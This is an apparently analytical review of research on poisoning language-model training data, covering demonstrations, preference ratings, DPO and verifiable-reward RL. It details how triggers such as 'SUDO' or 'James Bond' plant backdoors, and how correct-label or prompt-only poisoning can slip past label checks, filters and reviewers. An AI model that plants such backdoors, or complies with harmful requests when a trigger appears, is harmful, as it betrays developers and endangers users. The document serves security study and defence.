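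*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes the loss over a poisoned dataset as the sum of two parts, one for the clean examples and one for the examples with the trigger. The first preserves the model's ordinary behaviour, and the second teaches the backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple case. A small model learns to name the capital of a country, even when the user suggests a wrong city. In some training examples, a short phrase comes before the question and the answer agrees with whatever the user suggested. A working backdoor of this kind has an attack success rate near 100%, meaning that the model agrees with the wrong suggestion on nearly all test prompts that contain the phrase. Its accuracy on prompts without the phrase stays at about 88%.

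Anyone who knows the capital of Peru could see that those training answers are wrong. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) defines a poisoned dataset as one that pairs triggered prompts with answers the attacker chooses. In correct-label poisoning, the attacker can choose only answers that an honest writer might have given, so no training example shows the misbehaviour and the model must extrapolate to it.

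The simple word-weight model shows how this can happen. Let s be the evidence from the rest of a review, negative for a complaint, and let w be the weight that training has given to the planted phrase. Then

p(positive) = σ(s + w)

Suppose w has reached 2. A mild complaint with s = −1 has a 27% probability of being positive without the phrase and 73% with it, so the phrase changes the predicted label. A furious complaint with s = −3 goes from 5% to 27% and is still labeled negative. With wrong labels, the training data would include furious complaints marked as positive, and w would keep rising until it outweighed their negative scores. Correctly labeled data has no such examples to push w that high, so one would expect a weaker backdoor that fails on the clearest cases.

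### A hundred poisoned examples

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, compared the two kinds of poisoning in language models that follow instructions. They fine-tuned T5, an open model from Google, in sizes from 770 million to 11 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). They used ten training datasets with about 500 examples each. Half of the datasets were for judging whether a text is favourable, and half were for judging whether it is abusive.

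The trigger was the name "James Bond", and the aim was to make the models treat any text that mentioned him as positive. The researchers put poisoned examples into five of the ten datasets. They then tested the models on thirteen classification tasks not used in training, using negative texts with the name inserted.

| Poisoned examples | Labels | Negative texts judged positive |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Wrong | 92.8% |
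| 100 | Correct | 55.6% |
| 200 | Correct | 71.6% |
| 400 | Correct | 77.6% |

One hundred examples were about 2% of the training data. The backdoor was weaker when the labels were correct, and adding examples strengthened it by smaller and smaller amounts. The second hundred added 16 points, and the next two hundred added only 6. Even 400 correctly labelled examples, perhaps 8% of the data, produced a weaker backdoor than 100 with wrong labels.

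To select these correctly labelled texts, Wan and colleagues used another model to help find ones that were only marginally positive, much as Turner's group had used distorted photographs. They also had to discard many candidates by hand because the original labels were wrong.

Some of the errors would have happened without any poisoning. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a similar set-up with newer models. Those models judged about 20% of negative texts positive when the inserted name had never been planted as a trigger. This is only a rough guide to the earlier experiment because the models differ, but it suggests that the 55.6% reflects a real effect of poisoning, while the 24.8% that Wan and colleagues found in their smallest model, with 100 correct labels, may reflect hardly any.

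By using wrong labels, the researchers turned even a negative phrase, "this talentless actor", into a sign of a positive text. The wrong-label poisoning did not reduce ordinary test accuracy.

A second experiment by Wan and colleagues helps show how much of the training data a vendor would need to reach. They wanted the trigger to spoil the output on any task, including translation and summarising, and they gave the poisoned examples wrong answers. They had 756 training tasks and 119 test tasks of different kinds. Putting 756 poisoned examples into just two tasks had little effect, since scores on the test tasks fell by 10.6 points when the trigger appeared, compared with 8.1 points for an unpoisoned model. Spreading the same number of examples over 36 tasks produced drops of 43 to 46 points. A vendor that supplies one narrow project may therefore have trouble planting a backdoor that works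 on every task, even if it controls every prompt in that project, while a vendor that supplies dozens of projects is better placed.

### Changing only the instruction

Prompts for tasks like these usually have two parts, an instruction ("say whether this review is positive") and a text to apply it to. In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) changed the instruction and left the texts and labels alone. They poisoned four datasets, covering film reviews, hate speech, emotions in tweets and types of question, and in some tests altered as little as 1% of the training examples. They used poisoned instructions only with examples that had one chosen label. The attack succeeded if the model later gave that label to test items that should have had a different one.

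For comparison, the researchers made similar alterations to the texts instead, again with the labels unchanged. These are the average success rates over the four datasets for FLAN-T5, a version of T5 that Google had already trained to follow instructions:

| Alteration | Made to the text | Made to the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words inserted | 17% | 23% |
| Irrelevant sentence inserted | 21% | 36% |
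| Rewritten in biblical style | 17% | 88% |
| Rewritten with an unusual sentence structure | 46% | 86% |

The most successful instructions, which ChatGPT wrote for the purpose, had an average success rate of 95%. The poisoning barely changed accuracy on clean prompts, which was 95.6% on film reviews with or without it.

Xu and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models pay more attention to the instruction than to the text. They may be right, but the bottom two rows of the table have another likely explanation. A rewritten instruction has the same wording every time, whereas a hundred reviews in biblical style share only that style. In the top two rows, the trigger is equally fixed in both columns, and the instruction's advantage is much smaller.

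Instructions are a convenient place for a vendor to hide a trigger because people expect to see them repeated. In 2022, for example, OpenAI copied each contractor's instruction into several training items. A reviewer who notices the same sentence at the top of fifty prompts will probably assume, correctly, that somebody pasted it there.

The labels were correct for the original instruction, but they may not always have been correct for the instruction that replaced it, which is what matters to a client. One attack used an irrelevant question about getting into a PhD programme and still averaged 80%, but "positive" doesn't answer that question, and a reviewer who read the whole prompt would notice. Xu and colleagues concede that irrelevant instructions are easier to notice. The biblical and restructured instructions are better evidence of correct-label poisoning because they are meant to reword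 the original question, though they would also look a little strange in a commercial dataset.

The effect carried over to other tasks. The researchers poisoned models with one dataset, then tried the instruction on fifteen others, including some on word meanings and logical inference. The models often gave the label from the poisoned dataset regardless of the new question. For example, if "yes" had meant that a film review was positive, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one sentence followed from another.

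The largest models in the experiment were two versions of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, one pretrained only and one that Meta had also trained with human feedback to be a safe chat assistant. Poisoning succeeded less often in the chat version, at 76% versus 97% on film reviews, 46% versus 83% on hate speech, and 72% versus 84% on emotions. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that training with human feedback protects a model. But the chat version received that training before it was poisoned, whereas vendors' demonstrations normally go into a model before training with human feedback. The experiment does not show whether later feedback would remove an existing backdoor.

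### What correct labels cost an attacker

Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) conclude in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* that wrong-label poisoning needs at least 25 times fewer poisoned examples for a similar or better result. They worked mainly with the smallest FLAN-T5 (80 million parameters) and trained it to judge whether reviews were positive. The trigger was a short, neutral phrase.

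The factor of 25 fits one pair of experiments. With two large review collections combined, the researchers added the trigger phrase with wrong labels to 0.2% of one class (20 examples), or with correct labels to 5% of the other. Success was at or close to 100% in both cases. On SST2, a smaller collection of film reviews, 17 wrong-label examples achieved 100% and 181 correct-label examples 99%, a factor of about 11. In another comparison on SST2, with a single word as the trigger, seven wrong-label examples achieved about 41% and roughly 110 correct-label examples 50%, a factor of about 16. The researchers tried only a few poisoning rates, so these factors are approximate. A fair summary for this small model is that the attack needs between 10 and 25 times as many examples when the labels are correct.

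As with Turner's photographs, a model gains little from using the trigger when the rest of a correctly labelled example already indicates the answer. But if someone labels a complaint as positive, everything in the text except the trigger suggests a negative label, so the model can predict the given label only by using the trigger or memorising the example.

The word-weight model, in which a less expected label gives the phrase a bigger push, puts rough numbers on this. Suppose the model is right about typical reviews with probability q. A correctly labelled positive review then gives the phrase a push of 1 − q, and a mislabelled complaint gives it a push of q. The ratio is

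q / (1 − q)

which is 9 if q is 0.9, and 99 if q is 0.99. This covers only the first step of training, before the phrase has acquired any weight of its own, and a real language model is far more complicated. But it does suggest that the cost of correct labels depends on how easy the prompts are. On prompts where the model is right only 60% of the time, the ratio is 1.5, and falsifying labels would gain an attacker very little.

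That matters because film reviews are among the easiest prompts, and clients increasingly pay for prompts that their models fail on. A factor of 25 measured on film reviews could be much smaller for hard legal questions, but these studies have not tested that prediction. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes correct-label attacks on language as underexplored and more challenging than wrong-label ones.

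For easy prompts, the extra examples also make the phrase easier to find. In the earlier example of 10,000 reviews, the twenty with the planted phrase were 0.4% of the positive ones. When Raghuram and colleagues poisoned 1% with correct labels, the attack succeeded between 0.3% and 10% of the time, depending on the trigger word, so twenty would probably fail. Poisoning 5% of the positive reviews would take 250. Someone who read 200 of the 10,000 reviews at random would then see the phrase five times on average and have a 96% chance of seeing it at least twice, compared with 6% if only twenty reviews contained it.

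An attacker who uses correct labels can evade a check on the labels, but may have to repeat the trigger phrase so often that a client who reads the prompts has a decent chance of noticing it. The trigger is harder to notice if it is a common phrase, or a type of sentence rather than a particular one.

Making the trigger phrase read naturally also makes the attack less reliable. Raghuram and colleagues got their 99% success rate with the phrase in the same place in every review. When they put it at a random point, success fell to 64% on the same kind of film review and to between 13% and 17% on other collections. They think this is because the phrase interrupted sentences. When they placed it only between sentences, success recovered to 97% on the film reviews but reached no more than about 31% elsewhere. A vendor that writes its own prompts can make the phrase fit, but a phrase that fits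 naturally will appear in different positions and alongside different words.

The trigger need not reappear word for word to activate the backdoor. In one model, replacing "honest" in the planted phrase with "truthful" or "sincere" barely reduced the attack's success on film reviews. But using only one word from a three-word phrase usually failed. A client's testers could therefore find a backdoor by accident without using the exact trigger, but their wording would have to be fairly close to it.

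### Harmless answers that are not correct

In the experiments on reviews, the planted behaviour is a wrong verdict. A client would worry more about a trigger that makes a chatbot answer dangerous requests it should refuse. The obvious way to plant one is to put dangerous answers into the demonstrations, but a content filter may find them. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) tested whether the effect could appear without any harmful text in the answers. In their threat model, the attacker is a contractor, annotator or dataset provider who can add some prompts and answers but has no access to the model or the training code.

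The poisoned examples were harmful requests that the model normally refused, each with a one-word trigger added and only "Sure" as the answer. An equal number of harmful requests without the trigger were paired with ordinary refusals, and the remaining examples were harmless instructions. Tan and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples from 5 to 250 and the total number of examples from 1,000 to 10,000. They fine-tuned two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and tested them on 100 new harmful requests that the original models had refused. GPT-4o judged whether the responses were unsafe.

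With about 50 or more poisoned examples in the training data, the Llama models began nearly every response to a triggered request with "Sure". In 60% to 80% of cases they went on to produce harmful content, although no training answer had contained any. Without the trigger, the smaller model's rate of unsafe responses stayed below 15%. Adding still more poisoned examples, using a larger dataset or using the larger model made little difference.

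GPT-3.5, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service, also learned to answer "Sure" almost every time, but it stopped there and produced almost no harmful content. Tan and colleagues attribute this to stronger safety training. GPT-3.5 may instead have learned the examples more exactly, since the responses in them were only the word "Sure". The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it included only one closed model, which was trained with a different procedure.

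The answers in this experiment are harmless but incorrect, because the right response to a dangerous request is a refusal, not "Sure". A reviewer who judged the quality of the answers, rather than only scanning them for harmful text, could object to every poisoned example. Fifty different requests with the same one-word answer would also look odd to anyone who sorted the file. Tan and colleagues themselves distinguish harmless answers from correct ones, and call their labels benign rather than clean.

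Another version of the attack used no harmful prompts. The trigger was added to harmless requests, which were answered with "Sure". The model needed about 150 of these poisoned examples before it reliably said "Sure". The smaller Llama model then gave unsafe responses to about 20% of harmful requests with the trigger, compared with 5% without it. The poisoned examples would get past a content filter on both prompts and answers, but the effect is much weaker, and a reviewer would still notice that "Sure" doesn't answer the requests.

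The result is still relevant to correct-label poisoning, because the model did something that never appeared in its training examples. Even careful inspection of the answers does not reveal everything a model may learn from them.

### Counts, percentages and several triggers

The threshold near 50 resembles an earlier finding about fine-tuning by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-3.5 to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse otherwise. The number of poisoned examples largely determined success, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. A similar trigger did not set off the behaviour, and scores on standard tests of ability hardly changed. The poisoned answers contained harmful text,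 so these were not correct-label attacks. The researchers note that contractors often supply fine-tuning data and that attackers could infiltrate them, but say the feasibility of this has been studied less than that of attacks on web data.

If the same rule held for correct labels, a client could not protect itself by diluting one vendor's data with data from other sources. It may not hold, because more clean data makes a model better at recognising positive reviews. The better model makes a smaller error on a correctly labelled poisoned example, so training on that example links the phrase to the label less strongly. If the label is wrong, the error is larger and the link becomes stronger. Clean data might therefore weaken a correct-label backdoor while leaving a wrong-label one intact. Testing this would require holding the number of correctly labelled poisoned examples fixed and varying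 the amount of clean data over a wide range, which none of these studies did.

An attacker could also plant more than one trigger. Sivapiromrat and colleagues planted three names together in the training data of three small open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 3 billion parameters each. Each name appeared in 150 wrong-label examples. In Llama, "James Bond" succeeded 89.5% of the time as the only trigger and 88.2% of the time alongside the other two. The difference was less than two percentage points for every name in every model.

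Similar triggers also strengthened one another. When a Llama model was trained on "James Bond" alone, the word "James" made it misjudge 43% of negative texts. This rose to 71% when the training also included other names with closely related internal representations, but stayed at 43% with more distant names. A backdoor with several related triggers would therefore respond to a wider range of inputs, making it more dangerous but somewhat easier to discover by accident.

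The experiment does not show that a vendor could get around the problem of repetition by using ten phrases and repeating each one a tenth as often. Each of the three names had its full 150 examples, so these examples together made up about 9% of the training data, and their labels were wrong. Raghuram and colleagues suggest that an attacker could divide a fixed number of poisoned examples among synonyms, because they found that synonyms of a planted phrase often work, but they did not train a model that way.

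### From small models to frontier training

Most of these models are tiny by current standards, and even the largest are old. Data poisoning experiments have also used bigger models. *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, covers GPT-4o and 23 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. But those experiments fine-tuned finished models, which differs from adding a vendor's data to the training of a new one.

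The effect of model size is hard to extrapolate because it differed between experiments. In the first experiment by Wan and colleagues, the 3-billion-parameter model misjudged more than twice as many texts as the 770-million-parameter one. In their second, where the trigger degraded the output on any task, the largest model was the most robust, with an average drop of 25 points compared with 37 for the smallest. Xu and colleagues found that larger models were sometimes easier to poison, and Tan and colleagues saw little difference between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which should help an attacker, but they are also better at the task itself, which should hinder a correct-label attack. These results don't show which effect would be stronger in a frontier model.

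The number of passes through the training data also varies. The experiments on "James Bond" and those by Raghuram and colleagues used ten. When Wan and colleagues stopped after two, the success rate with wrong labels was 21% instead of 93%. The two studies of harmful requests used a single pass and still found strong effects, but their poisoned answers were plainly wrong. The correct-label results depend most on repeated passes, and a developer that goes through its demonstrations only once or twice might see a much weaker effect.

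Developers also continue training models after the demonstrations. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models on other datasets, and the attack still succeeded at least 74% of the time in every combination. Raghuram and colleagues got mixed results when they trained further on 20,000 clean restaurant reviews. Success fell from 99% to 86% on the film reviews they had poisoned, but from 73% to 13% on another collection of film reviews. Neither experiment resembles the long sequence of preference training and reinforcement learning that a commercial chatbot goes through, and Souly and colleagues say they have not tested whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive such realistic training.

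The greatest difference between the correct-label experiments and a vendor's demonstrations is probably in the answers. Each answer in the experiments was one of a handful of labels, so "correct" had a clear meaning. A vendor's demonstration might be a four-page memo, and there are many ways to write a good memo on the same subject. Whenever the trigger is in the prompt, the vendor could pick a version that recommends a certain supplier or leaves out a certain risk, and each memo might still be acceptable on its own. The one-word labels in the public datasets left no room for this kind of choice, so success rates measured on them are weak evidence of how well an attack that relies on it would work.

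## Triggers in prompts for preference ratings and reinforcement learning

A vendor that writes demonstrations can put anything in the answers. In preference collection and reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers, and the vendor's staff can influence them only through the prompt. They still decide which situations the model faces and can word a prompt to make a certain kind of answer likely. In preference collection, they often also decide which answer counts as better.

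### How a trigger reverses a ranking

The reward model learns by making −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ) small, where a is the preferred answer to the prompt x and b is the other one. A planted phrase can't work here as it did in the product reviews, where it acquired a weight of its own that counted towards a positive rating. If the reward model added a weight w to every answer whenever the prompt contained the phrase, the difference between the scores would be

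( r(x, a) + w ) − ( r(x, b) + w ) = r(x, a) − r(x, b)

and w would cancel out. The phrase can affect a ranking only by changing how much the reward model values something on which the two answers differ.

Suppose they differ in harmfulness, h(y), and the reward model scores an answer y as

r(x, y) = −c · h(y) + v · t(x) · h(y)

Here c is the usual penalty for harm, t(x) is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and v is how much the model has learned to reduce the penalty when the trigger is present. With the trigger the penalty is c − v, so the ranking reverses once v exceeds c. If the answers differ by one unit of harm and c is 1.5, the reward model gives the harmless answer an 82% chance of being the better one when there is no trigger. If v is 3, adding the trigger lowers that chance to 18%.

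Each training pair that contains the trigger changes v by an amount proportional to

(1 − p) · ( h(a) − h(b) )

where p is the probability that the reward model gave to the recorded preference. Pairs without the trigger don't change v at all, so clean data cannot correct it. The poisoned pairs also weaken c a little, but the far more numerous clean pairs restore it, and accuracy on ordinary prompts holds up.

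The sign of h(a) − h(b) determines whether the attack works, because v rises if the rater marks the harmful answer as better and falls if the rater is honest. Honest rating therefore makes the reward model penalize harm slightly more when the trigger is present. So a vendor cannot reverse this particular ranking by planting a phrase in harmful requests while rating the answers correctly.

Correct preferences offer more opportunity for a backdoor when the same feature makes answers to some prompts better and answers to others worse. Length, for example, helps when a prompt asks for a thorough explanation but not when it asks for a date. If the trigger phrase appears only in requests for explanations, raters will correctly prefer the longer answer nearly every time, and the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores whenever the phrase appears. The same could happen with caution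 or with naming products. The main experiments on reward models don't test this, because the attackers in them falsify the preferences.

### Reusing the prompts

Users never interact with the reward model, so the trigger matters only if the chat model learns it too. In reinforcement learning, the chat model learns only from the prompts it receives. If none of them contains the trigger, the reward model never applies the reversed ranking to the chat model's answers. But if the developer reuses the prompts from the preference data, they will include the vendor's prompts with the trigger. The chat model then answers those prompts and the reward model gives high scores to the harmful answers, without anyone reading the answers or the scores.

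In 2022, OpenAI used only customers' prompts for reinforcement learning. This would have blocked most of these attacks, because an attacker would have needed a trigger that customers happened to use.

Even with reuse, a reversed ranking may not be enough, because of the penalty for drifting away from the earlier model. If training found the best possible trade-off between reward and drift, the odds of a harmful answer against a harmless one would be

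new odds = old odds · exp( m / β )

where m is the margin by which the reward model prefers the harmful answer and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the earlier model gives the harmful answer about once in a thousand attempts and β is 0.1. A margin of 0.1 raises the harmful share to 0.3%, a margin of 0.5 raises it to 13%, and a margin of 1 raises it to 96%. In all three cases the reward model ranks the answers the wrong way round, but only the larger margins make much difference to users. Real training also stops short of the best trade-off, and it cannot reinforce an answer that the chat model never happens to write.

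### Rando and Tramèr's experiment

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, ran the founding experiment on this route. Their attacker is an annotator who writes harmful requests, adds a secret word to each, and marks the more harmful of the two answers as better. They aimed for a universal backdoor, in which the word would make the model comply with any harmful request, including requests on topics the attacker had never written about.

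They simulated the annotator by altering the harmlessness part of the dataset from Anthropic's early work. In a random share of about 42,500 comparisons, they added the word "SUDO" to the end of the prompt and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They trained LLaMA-2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how often the resulting reward models gave the higher score to the answer that people had originally preferred:

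| Comparisons poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

The 0.5% row represents only 212 comparisons. (One passage of the paper misprints this share as 0.05%.) If the trigger reversed every verdict, a reward model that is normally right 73% of the time would be right 27% of the time. The smaller model's accuracy fell that far at 10%, and 212 comparisons were enough to cause two thirds of that drop. Accuracy without the trigger hardly changed.

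The choice of trigger word made little difference, as six other triggers, one of them a single character, showed similar trends. Choosing the conversations carefully did not help much either. Poisoning only the most harmful ones worked better than random selection at a 3% poisoning rate, where accuracy with the trigger was 29.0% instead of 38.2%, but worse at 0.5%.

The chat model was much harder to poison. Rando and Tramèr ran reinforcement learning with the poisoned 7B reward models, reusing the same prompts, and compared the chat models' answers to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger word. In both sizes of chat model, the backdoor emerged only when they had poisoned 5% of the comparisons, or about 2,100, and it was stronger at 10%. They got a weaker backdoor at 3% by training on the prompts twice. Poisoning only the most harmful conversations about murder also worked at 3%, but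 this backdoor had limited effect on other topics.

Backdooring the chat model took about ten times as much poison as spoiling the reward model's accuracy. The formula for the odds suggests that the margin was part of the reason. Rando and Tramèr found that the reward model grew more confident in its reversed verdicts as they added poison, so the margin widened as errors became more common. Extra poison also put more triggered prompts into reinforcement learning, which gave the chat model more chances to write a harmful answer and be rewarded for it.

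They call poisoning 5% of the data likely impractical, but that depends on who the attacker is. The 20 or so people who produced most of Anthropic's early data contributed about 4% each on average. One of them could have nearly reached 5% alone, and a vendor could easily have reached it.

The attack relied on false labels as well as prompts, because the attacker falsified every poisoned preference, and the experiment assumed that nobody checked them. But wrong preferences are harder to spot than wrong ratings of film reviews. Anthropic's researchers had an agreement rate of 63%. If a second rater agrees with 63% of honest preferences and 37% of reversed ones, reversing 5% of the data lowers overall agreement only to 61.7%, a drop that few clients would investigate. Measuring each worker's agreement separately would reveal more, and having different people write the prompts and rank the answers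 would prevent this attacker from choosing the labels.

The evidence has other weak points. The answers in the dataset came from Anthropic's models rather than the ones under attack, so the attacker could not adapt the prompts to the target. Reinforcement learning was unstable, and some of the chat models produced useless text. Rando and Tramèr measured harm with a clean reward model's scores, so their results can't be compared directly with the attack success rates for demonstrations.

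### Whether fine-tuning alone is enough

Rando and Tramèr also trained the 7B model on their poisoned data using supervised fine-tuning alone. Even with 10% of the data poisoned, the trigger didn't work on unseen prompts, and they concluded that reinforcement learning made the backdoor universal. Later experiments do not support such a sharp distinction. For example, in the study that used "Sure" as the only poisoned answer, fine-tuning alone produced a trigger that worked on new harmful requests.

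Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, provide a closer comparison. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models on 24,500 demonstrations, of which 4,500 were refusals of harmful requests. In 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, they added a trigger phrase to the prompt and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. This produced an attack success rate above 90%. The difference in answers may explain why Rando and Tramèr's earlier attempt failed. Their poisoned demonstrations were replies that crowdworkers had rejected, some of which may have been only slightly worse than the preferred ones, whereas Sanderson and colleagues replaced refusals with outright compliance.

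Further training on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons cut the success rate almost to zero when the comparisons were clean, so later feedback can suppress a backdoor that came from demonstrations. But these comparisons teach a model to refuse harmful requests, which is the behaviour this backdoor switched off. They would probably do much less to suppress a backdoor that made a model recommend a certain supplier.

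Poisoning 5% of the comparisons had no meaningful effect on the chat version of the smallest Qwen model after reinforcement learning, unless the demonstrations were also poisoned. This result is harder to reconcile with Rando and Tramèr, who state that their attack also works with clean demonstrations, although they poisoned both stages for simplicity. Sanderson and colleagues give a reason to doubt that claim holds for newer models. A chat model that almost always refuses produces hardly any harmful answers for reinforcement learning to reward, and poisoned demonstrations make such answers more likely from the start.

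A client that tested each stage separately could therefore find both attacks negligible and still end up with a working backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues describe this mainly as a danger from several attackers, but a vendor that sells one client both demonstrations and comparisons can plant the backdoor alone by using the same trigger in both.

### Direct preference optimisation

Many developers skip the reward model. In direct preference optimisation, or DPO, the chat model trains directly on the preference pairs, making this quantity small:

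−log σ( β · log( π(a given x) / π₀(a given x) ) − β · log( π(b given x) / π₀(b given x) ) )

This is the reward-model formula, except that the score is how much more probable the answer has become since training began. The attack is easier because the chat model learns directly from the vendor's prompts, so they don't have to reappear in a later stage. In the smallest Qwen model, Sanderson and colleagues achieved a 100% success rate by poisoning 2% of the comparisons and nothing else. When they had also poisoned 0.5% of the refusals, about 23 demonstrations, poisoning 1% of the comparisons gave nearly the same result.

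Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest set of DPO experiments in *PoisonBench*, testing 21 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. In one attack, they added a short everyday question to 3% of the prompts in Anthropic's data and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the preferred answers to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. They measured how much more often the trained model mentioned the chosen subject when the question appeared.

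The average increase over the four subjects ranged from 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9b to 82 in Qwen-1.5-14b. Increases could also differ widely between subjects within one model. Llama-2-7b mentioned Trump 96 points more often but Tesla only 4. Larger models were not consistently more robust. The average increase in the Qwen-2.5 family went from 8 points in the smallest model to 78 in the largest, while in the Yi family the larger model was more robust. A client could hardly predict from these figures how its own model would react.

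This attack comes close to correct-label poisoning of preferences. A separate reward model gave the rewritten answers average scores between 57 and 61, against 59 to 61 for the original preferred answers and about 55 for the rejected ones. On average, the answer marked as better was still better, so many of the poisoned pairs would probably have passed a label check. However, the attacker has to write or edit the answers. A vendor that writes only prompts would have to get the model to mention Tesla on its own.

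In a second attack, Fu and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 5% of another dataset, choosing pairs that differed in one quality but were similar overall. When the trigger appeared, helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, while honesty scores never fell by more than 12. Switching to other preference-learning algorithms made only a modest difference. One variant designed to cope with noisy preferences was nearly as vulnerable as ordinary DPO.

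Unnatural triggers worked best. In the Tesla experiment, "SUDO" produced increases of 97 points in Llama-3-8b and 99 in Qwen-1.5-14b, compared with 6 and 65 for the everyday question and 7 and 3 for the word "please". People write "please" in many clean prompts, and the preferred answers to those prompts don't mention Tesla, so the model probably learns from the clean data to ignore the word. The model may therefore fail to learn a trigger chosen to escape reviewers' notice.

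The trigger can also be a rule rather than a fixed phrase. Fu and colleagues added the current year to every prompt, using 2022 or 2023 for clean examples and 2024 or 2025 for poisoned ones. Llama-3-8b scored 63 for helpfulness with the clean years and 27 with the poisoned ones. The model extended this split to years that had not appeared in training. It scored 28 with 2026 and 32 with 2027, while its scores with 2020 and 2021 were similar to those with the clean years.

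*PoisonBench* also reports that the logarithm of the subject's frequency rises in a straight line with the share of poisoned data, and infers that even minimal poisoning has a substantial effect. A line of that kind implies the opposite. For Tesla in Qwen-1.5-14b it is

log f = 154 r − 7.4

where f is the share of answers that mention Tesla and r is the share of the data that is poisoned. Each added percentage point of poison multiplies f by nearly five, but at 1% poisoning f would still be only about 0.3%. At 3% the line gives roughly 6%, far below the increase of 65 points in the main experiment, so it is not much use for prediction.

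### Choosing only the prompt and the vote

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) examines an attack by an ordinary user who writes prompts and votes the model's answers up or down, but writes none of the answers. A vendor whose staff write prompts and rate answers has the same powers over far more data.

The attacker words a prompt so that an ordinary answer and the attacker's preferred answer both follow its instructions, and the model gives each about half the time. The attacker then votes for the preferred one. The even split is useful because training barely changes an answer the model already gives almost every time, and an answer that never appears cannot receive a vote. In tests of the prompts, GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer 43% of the time, and two 7-billion-parameter models gave it 47% and 68% of the time. Hillel and colleagues simulated records of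 such exchanges for the training experiments.

They trained mainly Zephyr-7B, using a method called KTO that learns from single votes instead of pairs. Of 2,000 examples, 200 were poisoned. They then tested the model on questions without the attacker's special instructions:

| What the attacker planted | False or insecure option chosen, before | After | Effect on open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
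| An imaginary animal | 5% | 65% | None at this scale |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | None at this scale |
| Insecure code | Not given | 53% | Insecure code in 60% |

The paper also reports 97% and 93%, but these figures come from an upper-bound test in which the attacker also writes the answers.

An attacker who can only write prompts and vote on answers can make a model pick a falsehood when it appears next to the truth. Making the model produce the falsehood in open-ended answers is much harder. For the animal and the news, those answers reverted to what they had been before training, even when 40% of 5,000 examples were poisoned. In a preliminary test in which half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the falsehood appeared in 16% of answers. The insecure code spread more easily, probably because the model could already write it and only had to do so more often.

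The results also depend on the algorithm. With DPO instead of KTO, the model chose the false claim about the animal in 11% of multiple-choice questions and produced it in 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, but 11% is far below KTO's 65%. Diluting the poisoned data offered little protection. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time.

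None of this is a backdoor in the strict sense, since the planted claim has no secret trigger and would reach anyone who asked about the subject. But it shows how a prompt can make a label check nearly useless. The suspicious part is the prompt, and when both answers do what it asked, a reviewer has little basis for calling a vote for either one wrong.

### Tasks with automatic checkers

For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the reward model with a program that compares the final result with a reference answer or runs the code. A vendor that sells such tasks writes the prompt and the reference answer. The vendor has no preferences to falsify, and the reference answer can be correct.

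A common algorithm for this, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each prompt. It then gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = ( reward − average reward of the group ) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less so. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, the prompt has no effect. *Hail to the Thief* (2025), which examines this algorithm when several participants contribute answers, points out that every token in an answer receives the same advantage. Training therefore also reinforces anything else that appears in an answer with the correct result. The attackers in that study write the poisoned answers themselves, whereas a vendor would have to write a prompt that gets the model to produce the unwanted text.

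Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a backdoor by changing only the training prompts, not the checker. They mixed 200 poisoned prompts into sets of 8,000 to 13,000 tasks in mathematics, science or coding. Each poisoned prompt combined an ordinary task with a harmful request, with instructions that made the model lose the task's reward if it refused the request. Answers that complied and solved the task therefore scored above the group's average, and training made compliance more common.

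The attack was tested on five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models gave harmful responses to between 9% and 25% of requests with the trigger before training, and to between 60% and 76% afterwards. Training on clean tasks alone left the figure between 11% and 26%, so the trigger worked only because of the poisoned prompts. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 65.0% in mathematics with the poisoned prompts and 64.7% without them. The effect depended much more on the number of poisoned prompts than on the size of the dataset.

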